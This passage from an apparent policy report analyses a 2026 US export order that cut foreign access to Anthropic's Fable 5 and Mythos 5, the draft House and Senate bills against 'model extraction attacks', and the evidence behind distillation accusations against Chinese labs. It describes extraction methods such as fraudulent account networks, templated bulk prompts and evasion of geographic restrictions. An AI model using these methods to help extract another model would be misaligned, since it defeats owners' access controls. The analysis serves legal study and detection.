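The argument from distillation is also weak because it applies to a campaign of queries and not to a single query, and this weakness matters more for the bills of 2026. A developer that has collected 16 million exchanges may well have extracted something valuable, but a paralegal in Canada who asks for a summary of a contract gets only that summary. If distillation is what turns access into a release, only access that amounts to distillation should need a licence, and Commerce would have had to describe the pattern of use it meant, which Lutnick's letter did not do.

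It is also uncertain whether distillation played any part in the decision. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil or reverse-engineer it. Anthropic says the government never raised this with the company.

### A worldwide rule built on a list of countries

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to restrict access to the models for all foreign persons worldwide, and did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses they would serve. Mayer Brown accepts that there was a factual basis for concern, given the models' reported ability to find unknown flaws and write code to exploit them, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

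The best defence of the order's breadth is that section 744.22 also covers diversion, in which an item reaches a forbidden user through an innocent-looking one. A Russian intelligence agency would be unlikely to open an account in its own name, but it could use a front company in a third country or a borrowed American identity. Anthropic's explanation for the shutdown supports the government's case, because a company that cannot tell a Canadian from a Russian would have found a ban on Russians just as hard to apply. As Tech Policy Press concedes, nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, so a government may reasonably act before it has proof. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, adds in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that leaks matter more now that the United States has an able competitor close behind it, but he also warns that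 excessive control drives foreign buyers to other suppliers.

Rozenshtein notes that Commerce would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution against inadequate safeguards, but the two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were inadequate. If other models on the market could already do what Fable did in the Amazon report, the order kept very little from a foreign intelligence service.

The defence also explains only part of the order. Anthropic knew who its own foreign engineers were, so the difficulty of checking strangers was no reason to lock those engineers out. A more basic problem is that an adversary can route its access through any country. If that possibility is enough to justify a worldwide requirement, the list of countries in section 744.22 no longer limits anything. The government's case that the models were dangerous was stronger than its case that these two provisions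 authorised the order.

### The exception for published software

Anthropic had another possible defence, because the EAR do not apply to published software. Software is published when its owner makes it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Harvard Law Review considers the defence plausible and connects it to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

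The defence does not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could access. It probably fails for Fable 5 too, because publishing software ordinarily means letting the public have a copy. Fable 5 had been on open sale for three days and anyone could subscribe, but subscribers could only use the model and had no copy to pass on.

The exception makes the government's position awkward. The government has to claim that letting someone query Fable hands over the model, because otherwise there was no export to license. But then Anthropic had already handed the model over to everyone who signed up, which begins to resemble publication. Commerce could answer, perhaps successfully, that this was not publication because the terms of service restrict what customers receive. It would still have to argue that customers received the software without ever receiving a copy of it.

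### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but a customer challenged it in court. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. The company said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside and to block its enforcement while the case was pending.

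Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. The second claim faced a serious obstacle because ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from that law's judicial-review provisions. Legion also invoked IEEPA, the sanctions statute, which protects "informational materials" from regulation. But Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA, and ECRA has no equivalent protection.

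Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court has ruled on the government's theory. BIS has not disowned it. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they bypass the voluntary review process that the president set up on 2 June. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Mayer Brown suggests a more regular process, in which BIS would publish a control stating the technical thresholds that concern it, so that every developer could tell whether the control applied to its models.

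### Nationality instead of conduct

Whether the order applied depended on who the user was, regardless of what they did with the model. It covered Legion's employees in Canada even if they only used the model to draft contracts. It did not cover an American citizen who sent Fable 20,000 faulty programs and saved the explanations to train a rival model, although that conduct is much closer to what the distillation bills address. The order also covered a Chinese developer using accounts opened under false American names, but Anthropic could not identify such a developer. The order stopped that developer only because Anthropic had cut off all users.

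The June order applied even to foreign customers whom Anthropic had authorised. The 2026 bills would exempt customers who use a model with its owner's authorisation, but that exemption would have defeated the purpose of the June order, because Commerce was overriding Anthropic's decision to authorise those customers. In a distillation case, by contrast, the government would normally be enforcing a refusal that the owner had already made.

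In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees the episode as part of a shift from controlling things to controlling who may use them, under what conditions and for what purposes. He warns that this makes companies gatekeepers who must monitor their users and judge their intent. Under the June order, access depended only on who the users were.

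Anthropic was already sorting requests by content. When Fable 5 launched, it redirected some requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older model, as Hawley reported in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*. Before the order was withdrawn, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the behaviour in the Amazon report, whatever the user's nationality. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

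## How the 2026 bills define a prohibited pattern of queries

Under both distillation bills, officials would look for foreign parties that had carried out a "model extraction attack", and the government could then act against them. The definition of that term determines which streams of queries count as one. Neither bill would require a licence to answer a foreign customer, which Anthropic needed under the June order.

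The House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, borrows definitions of "item" and "reexport" from the Export Control Reform Act. These terms suit trade in goods, and no later provision of the bill uses them. The Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, leaves them out, but its sponsors still present distillation as a way round export law. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), the announcement by the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, says that extraction attacks "evade U.S. export controls". Under the reasoning of BIS's cloud opinions, an ordinary query is not an export, so the phrase is fair only in the looser sense that distillation weakens the chip controls.

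### Where the bills stand

Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the House bill on 15 April 2026, eight days before the White House issued NSTM-4. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0.

Huizenga later tried to pass the distillation bill as part of the annual defence authorisation act, to which members often attach other bills because it is so likely to become law. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 16 June, would have added the whole bill as a new Division E. It kept the April bill's definition of an attack word for word, including a misprint ("in a coordinated matter"). The main change was to move the job of identifying attackers from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

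The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers on 8 December. Huizenga's division is not among the nine divisions of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Division E is now a State Department authorisation, and no division's title refers to AI models or their theft.

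The export measures included in the defence bill restrict exports of chips and the machines that make them. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three measures aimed at China to the bill. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, confirms that all three are in the December text. It does not mention distillation. This is strong evidence that Congress left out the distillation bill as a whole, but weaker evidence that it left out every part, because a short provision could still be in the last division, "Other Matters". Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the defence bill within days.

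The BLADE Act dates from 5 August and has four sponsors, two from each party. One of them, Tim Scott, chairs the Banking Committee, to which the U.S. Senate referred the bill. Another, Andy Kim, had helped to introduce the Match Act in April (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill*, 2026). In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the House bill. Both distillation bills were therefore still proposals at the end of the year, and Congress could still correct the faults in their wording.

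### The elements of an attack

The House bill defines a model extraction attack as "the unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The extraction must also involve at least one of three wrongs:

- getting round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
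- breaking terms of use that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

Suppose the developer with the 20,000 faulty programs works in Shenzhen and sends them to the stronger model through forty accounts opened under American names, because the model's American owner does not serve customers in China. The developer has evaded a geographic restriction and used false credentials, and if the owner's terms prohibit training on outputs, it has broken those too. Any one of these acts would be enough under the bills.

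If the same company sent the same programs through the same forty accounts to repair its own software, it would deceive the owner just as much, but it would not be carrying out an attack, because it would not be building another model. The two cases differ only in the company's purpose, which the owner cannot see.

The BLADE Act's definition of an attack is broader than its sponsors' description. In announcing the bill, they said that these attacks "typically" circumvent technical controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials and violate terms of use. The definition joins the three with "or", so an attack need involve only one of them. A developer that uses its real name and pays for access can still commit an attack if it trains on the answers in breach of the owner's terms.

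Neither bill defines "extracting" or "capabilities". The findings that open each bill give model weights and model architectures as examples of capabilities, but an ordinary distiller obtains neither. Read literally, the findings describe the theft of a file. A court would more likely take "capabilities" in its everyday sense of what a model can do, because the definition also refers to the use of outputs in training.

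A developer that uses a stronger model without permission to grade its own model's attempts probably commits an attack, because the grades "improve" another model. An engineer who has the stronger model write part of the software that will run a training job is harder to classify. The engineer is using the model to "develop" another one, but has arguably only bought some programming and extracted no capability. If "extracting" just means getting useful answers, the definition covers the engineer too.

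The definition sets no minimum scale, although NSTM-4 objected to "industrial-scale" campaigns and the BLADE Act has "Large-scale" in its title. A student in Toronto who trains a small model on 500 of another model's answers, in breach of the owner's terms, meets every element, even if the student's model doesn't compete with the original or doesn't work. The bills leave officials to decide whether to pursue such cases.

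The targeted model must be closed-source in the usual sense, and its owner must control access by contract. A third party may host the model if the owner specifically authorises it, so a closed model sold through a cloud company still qualifies. The owner must be a "United States person", so a Chinese laboratory that distilled a French company's closed model would fall outside both bills.

Two of the wrongs overlap. The access controls that a distiller must not circumvent can be "technical, contractual, or other". A contractual access control is presumably a term such as "no users in Russia". If breaking such a term counts as circumventing it, the owner's contract is relevant to both wrongs, and circumvention does not require a specific ban on training. A company whose terms said nothing about training could then rely on almost any condition of access. The drafters could prevent this by deleting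 "contractual" from the list of controls.

### Inferring purpose

Both bills let officials work out purpose from behaviour. The House bill provides that "the purpose of querying may be inferred from the totality of circumstances" and lists four kinds of circumstance.

- **The shape of the traffic.** This includes its volume, structure, pattern, coordination and timing. The developer in Shenzhen sends 20,000 prompts built on one template, perhaps at a steady rate through the night.
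- **Concentration on particular capabilities.** The developer asks only about faults in code. A person using a chatbot for daily work would also ask about holidays and spreadsheets.
- **Coordinated accounts.** Each of the forty accounts might send 500 programs, with no program sent twice, which suggests that one operator divided up the work.
- **Fit with another model's development.** The queries might stop a week before the developer begins a training run, or move to the owner's newest model on the day of its release.

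The clause gives no figures or weights. The word "including" allows officials to consider other circumstances, and "or" suggests that a single kind could be enough if it were striking. The word "may" permits an inference without requiring one, and the clause does not make the customer prove its innocence.

An owner can find the first three kinds of circumstance in its own records, but somebody must suspect a particular laboratory and know when it trained its model before they can judge the fit with that model's development. The fit is also probably a poor way to tell distillers from other AI companies. Engineers at AI companies write the most code in the months before a release, so a company that uses an American model only as a programming assistant will tend to show the same correlation.

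The clause applies only to purpose. Officials would still have to establish that the customer lacked authorisation, extracted capabilities, and committed one of the three wrongs. This looks like a substantial protection for honest heavy users. If a research group sent a million queries through coordinated accounts, officials might correctly infer that it was training a model, but there would be no attack if the owner of the queried model had agreed to the project. Each bill also expressly excludes authorised training.

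The clause is better read as confirming that officials may infer purpose, which they could do anyway, and as leaving the other elements to ordinary proof. A lawyer for an accused developer could argue that, by naming only purpose, Congress meant to forbid inference on the other elements, but that argument is weak. Officials and juries routinely draw conclusions from circumstantial evidence without a statute's permission, and forty accounts with forty invented names are good evidence of false credentials. Whether access was authorised should usually be easy to prove, since the owner knows what it agreed to, provided that it also knows who its customer is.

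The protection is weakest when the alleged wrong is breach of a ban on training. A software company in Lyon might send 20,000 of its clients' programs to an American model over a weekend, through one paid account in its own name, and ask the model to find, explain and correct each fault. Its traffic would have the same volume, template and narrow subject as the distiller's, although the company had evaded no control and lied to nobody. If officials inferred from the traffic that the company meant to train a model, and the owner's terms prohibited training, they would also be close to finding a breach, because the breach consists of the use they had inferred. The lack of authorisation would follow from the same terms, so one mistaken inference could satisfy most of the definition.

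The company in Lyon has a partial defence under this wording, because the querying must actually violate the terms, and a company that only intends to train on answers may not have trained on any. Officials who took this defence seriously would look for evidence of training, such as an employee's statement or telltale patterns in a released model's output. Neither bill requires them to do so or specifies how certain they must be. Evasion of controls and false credentials are safer grounds for a finding, because both rest on facts that do not depend on the customer's purpose.

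### How the Senate text differs

The BLADE Act follows the House definition closely, but several small changes affect its reach.

| Point | House bill | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct that must involve a wrong | "such querying" | "such extraction" |
| Whose ban on training counts | "the owner or authorized provider" | "the owner" |
| Purpose that officials may infer | "the purpose of querying" | "the purpose of extraction" |
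| Foreign parties covered | "any foreign person or entity" | "any foreign person" |
| Meaning of "United States person" | Not defined | Citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States |

The House bill refers to "such querying" but has mentioned only "extracting" up to that point, so a reader has to infer that the phrase means extraction by means of queries. The inference is easy, and a court would probably make it. The Senate's BLADE Act corrects the grammar by using "such extraction" and also replaces the references to querying in the inference clause, so its definition no longer mentions queries.

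The Senate definition, in the BLADE Act, is wider than the House definition. If an intruder breaks into an American company's servers, copies the file of weights and uses it to build another model, the House definition probably does not apply, because the intruder has sent no queries. The BLADE Act definition arguably does apply, because the intruder has extracted the model's capabilities by circumventing a technical control. The Senate wording therefore fits the findings about stolen weights better, although other laws already cover such a theft.

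The same fix makes the Senate's inference clause less useful. Under the House version, an official looks at a stream of queries, which is neutral in itself, and infers its purpose. Under the Senate version, an official may infer the purpose of "extraction" from the volume and timing of "the extraction activity", which assumes that extraction has already taken place. A customer could object that the official must first show that 20,000 requests for corrections were extraction and not ordinary use. But the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the purpose, so the reasoning is circular. The Senate drafters could avoid this by restoring "querying" in the inference clause only.

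The Senate's BLADE Act omits the words "or authorized provider", which affects customers who reach a model through an intermediary. Suppose a bank in Munich uses an American model through a cloud company, and only the cloud company's contract bans training on the outputs. If the bank trains a model on them, it breaks a term set by an authorised provider. That is enough under the House bill but not under the BLADE Act, because the owner did not set the term. The two bills will often give the same result, since an intermediary can pass on the owner's terms. Where they differ, the BLADE Act is easier to defend, because it prevents a reseller from turning its customers into attackers by writing a stricter contract than the owner wanted. However, it would fail to cover some distillers if an owner relied on its resellers to impose the ban.

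### Who can be an attacker

The definition of an attack applies to anyone, including an American company that distils a rival's model in breach of its terms. The bills exclude Americans at a later step, by directing officials to identify only attackers that are "entities of concern" ("persons of concern" in the Senate bill). Only a foreign party can qualify, and it can do so in three ways.

A party qualifies if it is located, is headquartered or has an ultimate parent in a country of concern, or if it acts under the direction or control of such a party. The countries of concern are Russia and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The government can add others from a BIS list of countries under US arms embargoes, but only by a formal designation.

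The third way covers a foreign party from any country that "is conducting or attempting to conduct a model extraction attack" against an American-owned model. The company in Lyon is therefore an entity of concern if it is training a model on the answers in breach of the owner's terms, even though it has no connection with China or Russia. The official title of each bill refers to "foreign adversaries", but the text extends to laboratories in France, Canada or South Korea. One argument for this breadth is that a list of countries would encourage Chinese developers to work through independent partners elsewhere. However, the United States could end up accusing a company in an allied country over what is essentially a contractual dispute.

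The present-tense word "conducting" creates a gap. A Chinese laboratory that finished distilling last year is still an entity of concern because of its location. The company in Lyon is no longer "conducting" an attack once it stops, so it may drop out of the category before officials identify it. Congress probably did not intend this, because the bills also direct officials to look for past attacks. Adding "has conducted" would close the gap.

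The House bill is also unclear about who is foreign. It defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a United States person but never defines "United States person". The phrase "any foreign person or entity" is ambiguous too, because "foreign" may not apply to "entity". If it does not, an American company controlled by a Chinese one could count. The BLADE Act settles both points by covering only foreign persons and by defining a United States person broadly.

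That breadth has some odd results. Lutnick's order in June treated a Brazilian student in Boston as a foreign person. Under the BLADE Act, the same student is a United States person while in the country, and so is a Chinese engineer who distils a model while visiting California. An American-incorporated subsidiary of a Chinese company is also a United States person, so officials could not name it, though they could name the parent if they could show that the parent carried out the attack. It is less clear how the definition treats a company with offices in both the United States and China, because "person" includes entities and the bill does not explain when an entity is "located" somewhere.

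The bills deal separately with businesses that supply accounts to barred users. The bills call them "fraudulent account network providers", and this report calls them proxy account networks. A provider must act "knowingly and intentionally", words that do not appear in the definition of an extraction attack. The accounts must allow an entity of concern to get past a location-based restriction. Both bills exempt services that disguise a user's location so that people in countries of concern can reach the internet for free expression, provided that the services do nothing more.

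The initial assessment could miss an independent reseller in Singapore, because it covers only providers that are themselves entities of concern. The reseller is not in China, takes no orders from there and may never distil anything itself. Later routine assessments do not have that limit. The initial assessment's narrower scope is strange, since the Chinese campaigns depended heavily on bought accounts.

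### Bank deposits and the purpose of evasion

American law has long inferred intent from repeated transactions that look innocent one by one. For example, US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, and federal law makes it a crime to split a transaction into smaller ones to evade the report, a practice called structuring.

The leading case, *Ratzlaf v. United States*, reached the Supreme Court in 1994. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and brought it $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment that large but could accept a cashier's cheque, and it provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks told him they also had to report large cash transactions. He then bought cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000.

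Ratzlaf was clearly avoiding the reports, but the statute then punished only "willful" violations. The Court held, five to four, that the government also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ginsburg wrote that splitting cash is not always sinister, and gave the example of a shopkeeper who makes two deposits of $9,500 a week because she fears a tax audit. She also noted that a jury may infer knowledge from conduct.

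Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring later that year, so prosecutors no longer have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. They must still prove that the defendant knew about the reports and split the money to avoid them. The distillation bills require less knowledge than even the amended law. A foreign developer must intend to build or improve a model, but it need not know that the owner's terms forbid this. The difference matters for a developer that signed up openly and never read the terms, but has no practical effect for one hiding behind forty false names.

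The pattern of deposits in a structuring case is also stronger evidence than a pattern of queries. The $10,000 threshold is fixed and public, and few people have an honest reason to make nine cash deposits of $9,900 in a week. Distillation has no equivalent threshold, and a customer with a large archive of code may have an excellent reason to send 20,000 similar prompts. The closest parallel would be a developer that kept each of its accounts slightly below the model owner's rate limit, the number of queries an account may send in a given time.

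For years the Internal Revenue Service used civil forfeiture, which does not require a conviction, to take money from restaurants and small shops that had repeatedly deposited just under $10,000. Much of that money came from lawful business. The service announced in 2014 that it would largely stop seizing lawfully earned money on this ground, and Congress restricted the practice by law in 2019. The trouble arose when officials could act on the pattern of deposits without proving its purpose at trial. The distillation bills risk the same problem because they would also operate through official findings rather than trials, and the pattern they rely on is more common among honest people than repeated deposits just under $10,000.

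### Futures orders and the intent to cancel

Spoofing is the closer comparison because it involves high-speed electronic activity and large logs. A spoofer in a futures market places orders intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. The orders give other traders a false impression of supply or demand, and the spoofer profits when the price moves. Congress expressly banned the practice in 2010. Cancelling an order is legal in itself, and fast traders do it constantly, so whether a cancelled order is a crime depends entirely on what the trader intended when placing it.

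Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under the ban. In 2011 he used two computer programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and much larger ones on the other. To sell a few contracts at a slightly higher price, for instance, the programs placed large orders to buy. The apparent demand pushed the price up, somebody accepted his small order, and the programs cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. They then did the reverse to buy the contracts back cheaply.

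The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld his conviction in 2017, and its opinion in *United States v. Coscia* gives the figures. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. On a second exchange, he placed 24,814 large orders in about two months and traded on only 0.5% of them, while other traders filled about 52% of his 6,782 small orders. His average order there was 1,592% of the size of his average trade, compared with 91% to 264% for other participants.

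These numbers are persuasive because they show that Coscia's large orders behaved quite differently from his small ones, and that his trading looked nothing like that of others in the same market. The inference clauses in the distillation bills require neither comparison. Officials could check how many of an owner's other customers send 20,000 prompts on one template, or whether a suspect's traffic differs from that of an ordinary software company, but a count of queries alone would also satisfy the wording.

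Prosecutors had more than figures, because the programmer who built the software testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to work like a decoy and to pump the market. The design of the programs confirmed this, since they cancelled the large orders after a very short time, as soon as anyone began to fill them, or once the small order had gone through. A program that withdraws an offer at the first sign of acceptance is very hard to explain as an attempt to trade. The court used this evidence to distinguish Coscia from honest traders whose orders expire automatically if the market changes, because those traders are willing to trade when they place the order.

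Investigators of distillation would want the same kind of evidence, such as the script that sent the prompts, the folder where the answers were saved, or an engineer willing to explain both. If the developer is in China, an American court normally cannot obtain any of it. The futures exchanges also recorded the whole offence, from the placing of each order to its cancellation, whereas a model owner's record ends when the answer leaves its computers, before any training has begun.

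## What query records show about intent, and how often they mislead

A model owner's investigators have only logs of prompts and answers, and some details about each account, to decide whether a customer is distilling. Since February 2026, American AI companies and the US government have announced several findings of distillation, most against named Chinese developers. Researchers have measured how often automatic detectors make mistakes, though under fairly artificial conditions.

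### One query and many

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a prompt similar to those that distillers sent in bulk. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights grounded in real data, with complete reasoning. A consultant preparing for a client meeting might send the same prompt. Nobody could tell from the prompt alone whether the sender wants the analysis or a training example, because the same answer serves both purposes.

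A large set of prompts is more informative than a single prompt, partly because investigators can see how much of a skill it covers. A working programmer asks about the faults in her own code, which tend to be a few common mistakes. The developer in Shenzhen wants its student model to handle all kinds of faults, so its 20,000 programs have to include rare ones as well. An investigator who sorted those programs by type would find a wider range of faults than one programmer would meet in a week. A large set can also show that the prompts repeat a template. Anthropic describes variations of the data-analyst prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

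Payment details and timing can help investigators identify a customer. If forty accounts in different names use one bank card, or all start and stop within the same minute, one operator probably runs them. But a business can have many reasons for running forty accounts, so this evidence reveals little about the customer's purpose. The content of the prompts is more useful for judging purpose, though it rarely shows who the customer is. Investigators need evidence of both identity and purpose to accuse a named laboratory of distillation.

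### Anthropic's disclosures

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting abilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic observed accounts with identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and inferred that one operator was spreading its work across them. In different prompts, the accounts' users asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, write out the reasoning behind completed answers, and produce politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted the rewritten questions to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Anthropic also traced the accounts to particular researchers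 through request metadata, the technical details that accompany each query. It identified Moonshot by matching metadata to the public profiles of the company's senior staff.

The evidence of MiniMax's purpose is more striking. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the timing of the queries with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The 2026 bills would let officials infer purpose from this kind of match between queries and another model's development.

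Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published mostly its conclusions: the totals, a description of the signals and the approximate prompt. It had good reasons to withhold the logs and lists of accounts, since logs contain customers' data and would help the next distiller. Without them, outsiders can judge only whether the account is plausible. Anthropic says that unnamed industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms, which is reassuring but equally hard to check. Anthropic also competes with the three accused laboratories and cites their conduct as an argument for chip controls. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

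A fourth accusation followed in June, when Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the report carried by Euronext (2026).

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026, attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The counts were much higher than before.

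| Laboratory | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |

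Anthropic also gave no count for SenseTime, the seventh laboratory. The DeepSeek figure weakens Sokhansanj's argument that a leading Chinese developer had made very few queries, at least for the models DeepSeek has trained since.

The totals count queries, not training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed its answers back, so part of the traffic was ordinary questions from people who thought they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. Zhipu used most of its queries to clean material it had already collected.

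The September report also contains better evidence of purpose than any query count. SenseTime used Claude to write the software for its distillation work and to launch and monitor its training runs. When a customer asks a model to help train another model on its answers, investigators don't have to infer the purpose from volume and timing. Such requests are closer to the programmer's testimony in Coscia's trial than to the trading statistics. Finding them is partly luck, because the distiller must have used the same company's model for its engineering.

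### The accounts of OpenAI, Google and the US agencies

In its memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI wrote that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways round its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, as quoted by The News. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026).

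These claims are potentially stronger evidence than traffic statistics because they concern what particular people did, but they are harder for outsiders to assess. OpenAI presumably used accounts and their requests to infer who the users were and what they wanted. A reader of the memo would need the account records to test either inference. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

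Google made a more general claim. Its threat-intelligence group documented attempts to extract abilities from Gemini and found that they had become more common over the preceding year, according to Just Security's summary. In April testimony to the House select committee, Mahmood (2026) lists Google among the companies that have accused Chinese firms. The increase shows that Google is seeing more traffic it regards as suspicious, but a trend gives an accused company little specific to rebut.

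The September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad. According to Kelley, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. The list overlaps with Anthropic's but adds StepFun and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The agencies went further than the companies by asserting that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", according to CyberScoop. They based this partly on the scale of the campaigns, which is good evidence of effort but doesn't reliably show that a developer depends on distillation. A developer could collect billions of tokens and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers. Anthropic offers some indirect support for the agencies' claim. It reports that distillation brought significant gains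 in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Those experiments make large gains plausible, but they do not measure what any Chinese laboratory obtained.

### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released six days earlier. He wrote on X that the company had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of American models. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he did not explain how the government knew this. Moonshot had not answered a request for comment when the article appeared.

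Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had distilled American models and that it had used Fable in particular for K3. Anthropic's September figures support the first claim, but the second fits the dates less well. Allowing for the interruption caused by Lutnick's order, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about eighteen days when K3 came out. A developer with a working system for collecting answers might make some use of that time, especially in the last stages of training, but it would have had little time to build a model around Fable's answers.

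Anthropic does not confirm the second claim either. It says Moonshot sent the vast majority of one large batch of requests to Opus, a less capable line of Claude models. The only attempt to distil Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. The government may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or that neither can publish, but the public evidence supports an accusation of distilling Claude much better than one of distilling Fable. The difference could matter if a penalty depended on which model a developer had copied.

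*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some drew attention to K3's technical innovations. Those innovations are relevant to how much Moonshot needed distillation, but a developer can design a better model and still train it on the outputs of another developer's model.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and pointing to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The timing argument has some force in the case of Fable. The double-standard charge does not contradict the accusation, and it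 leaves out permission, since some Chinese developers publish their models' weights for others to use.

### Innocent customers with the same patterns

Honest customers can produce most of the signals in these disclosures. For example, a firm that tests AI models and sells the results might send each model the same 20,000 questions, all on one template and designed to cover a skill thoroughly. When a new model comes out, the firm would move its traffic to it within a day, as MiniMax did, because clients want the scores at once. It would also keep the answers so that it could mark them.

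The query records of a data-labelling company look more like DeepSeek's. Suppose an insurer hires the company to sort two million complaints into twelve categories. For each complaint, the company gives the model a rubric and asks for a category and a short justification. An investigator would see a huge number of queries on one narrow subject, all using the same template to set a grading task. The investigator could not tell from the prompts whether the labels were going into a spreadsheet for the insurer's managers or into another model's training set.

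Academics can have legitimate reasons to ask a model for its reasoning. A team studying how models make mistakes in mathematics might give Claude thousands of problems and ask it to explain every step, using six students' accounts charged to one university card. If a script submitted the problems overnight, the accounts would share payment details, timing and content. Honest academics are also likely to face extra checks. Anthropic found that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened verification for all three.

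Resellers almost inevitably produce the signals of coordination. A business that provides a writing assistant to 300 schools may send every pupil's request through a few accounts paid for with one card. Its traffic would be enormous but varied, which would help to clear it if investigators looked at content as well as volume. However, if one of the reseller's customers were a distiller, the distiller's queries would reach the model owner under the reseller's name, and the reseller might not know that the distillation was happening.

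False identities and stolen bank cards are much harder to explain innocently, but even they do not prove distillation. People in countries that Anthropic does not serve also buy access from proxy account networks for everyday work. These users break Anthropic's rules, and their accounts may have been opened with stolen cards, but most of them are not training models. A false identity is therefore good evidence that a user is barred, but much weaker evidence of what the user is doing.

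### How well detectors work

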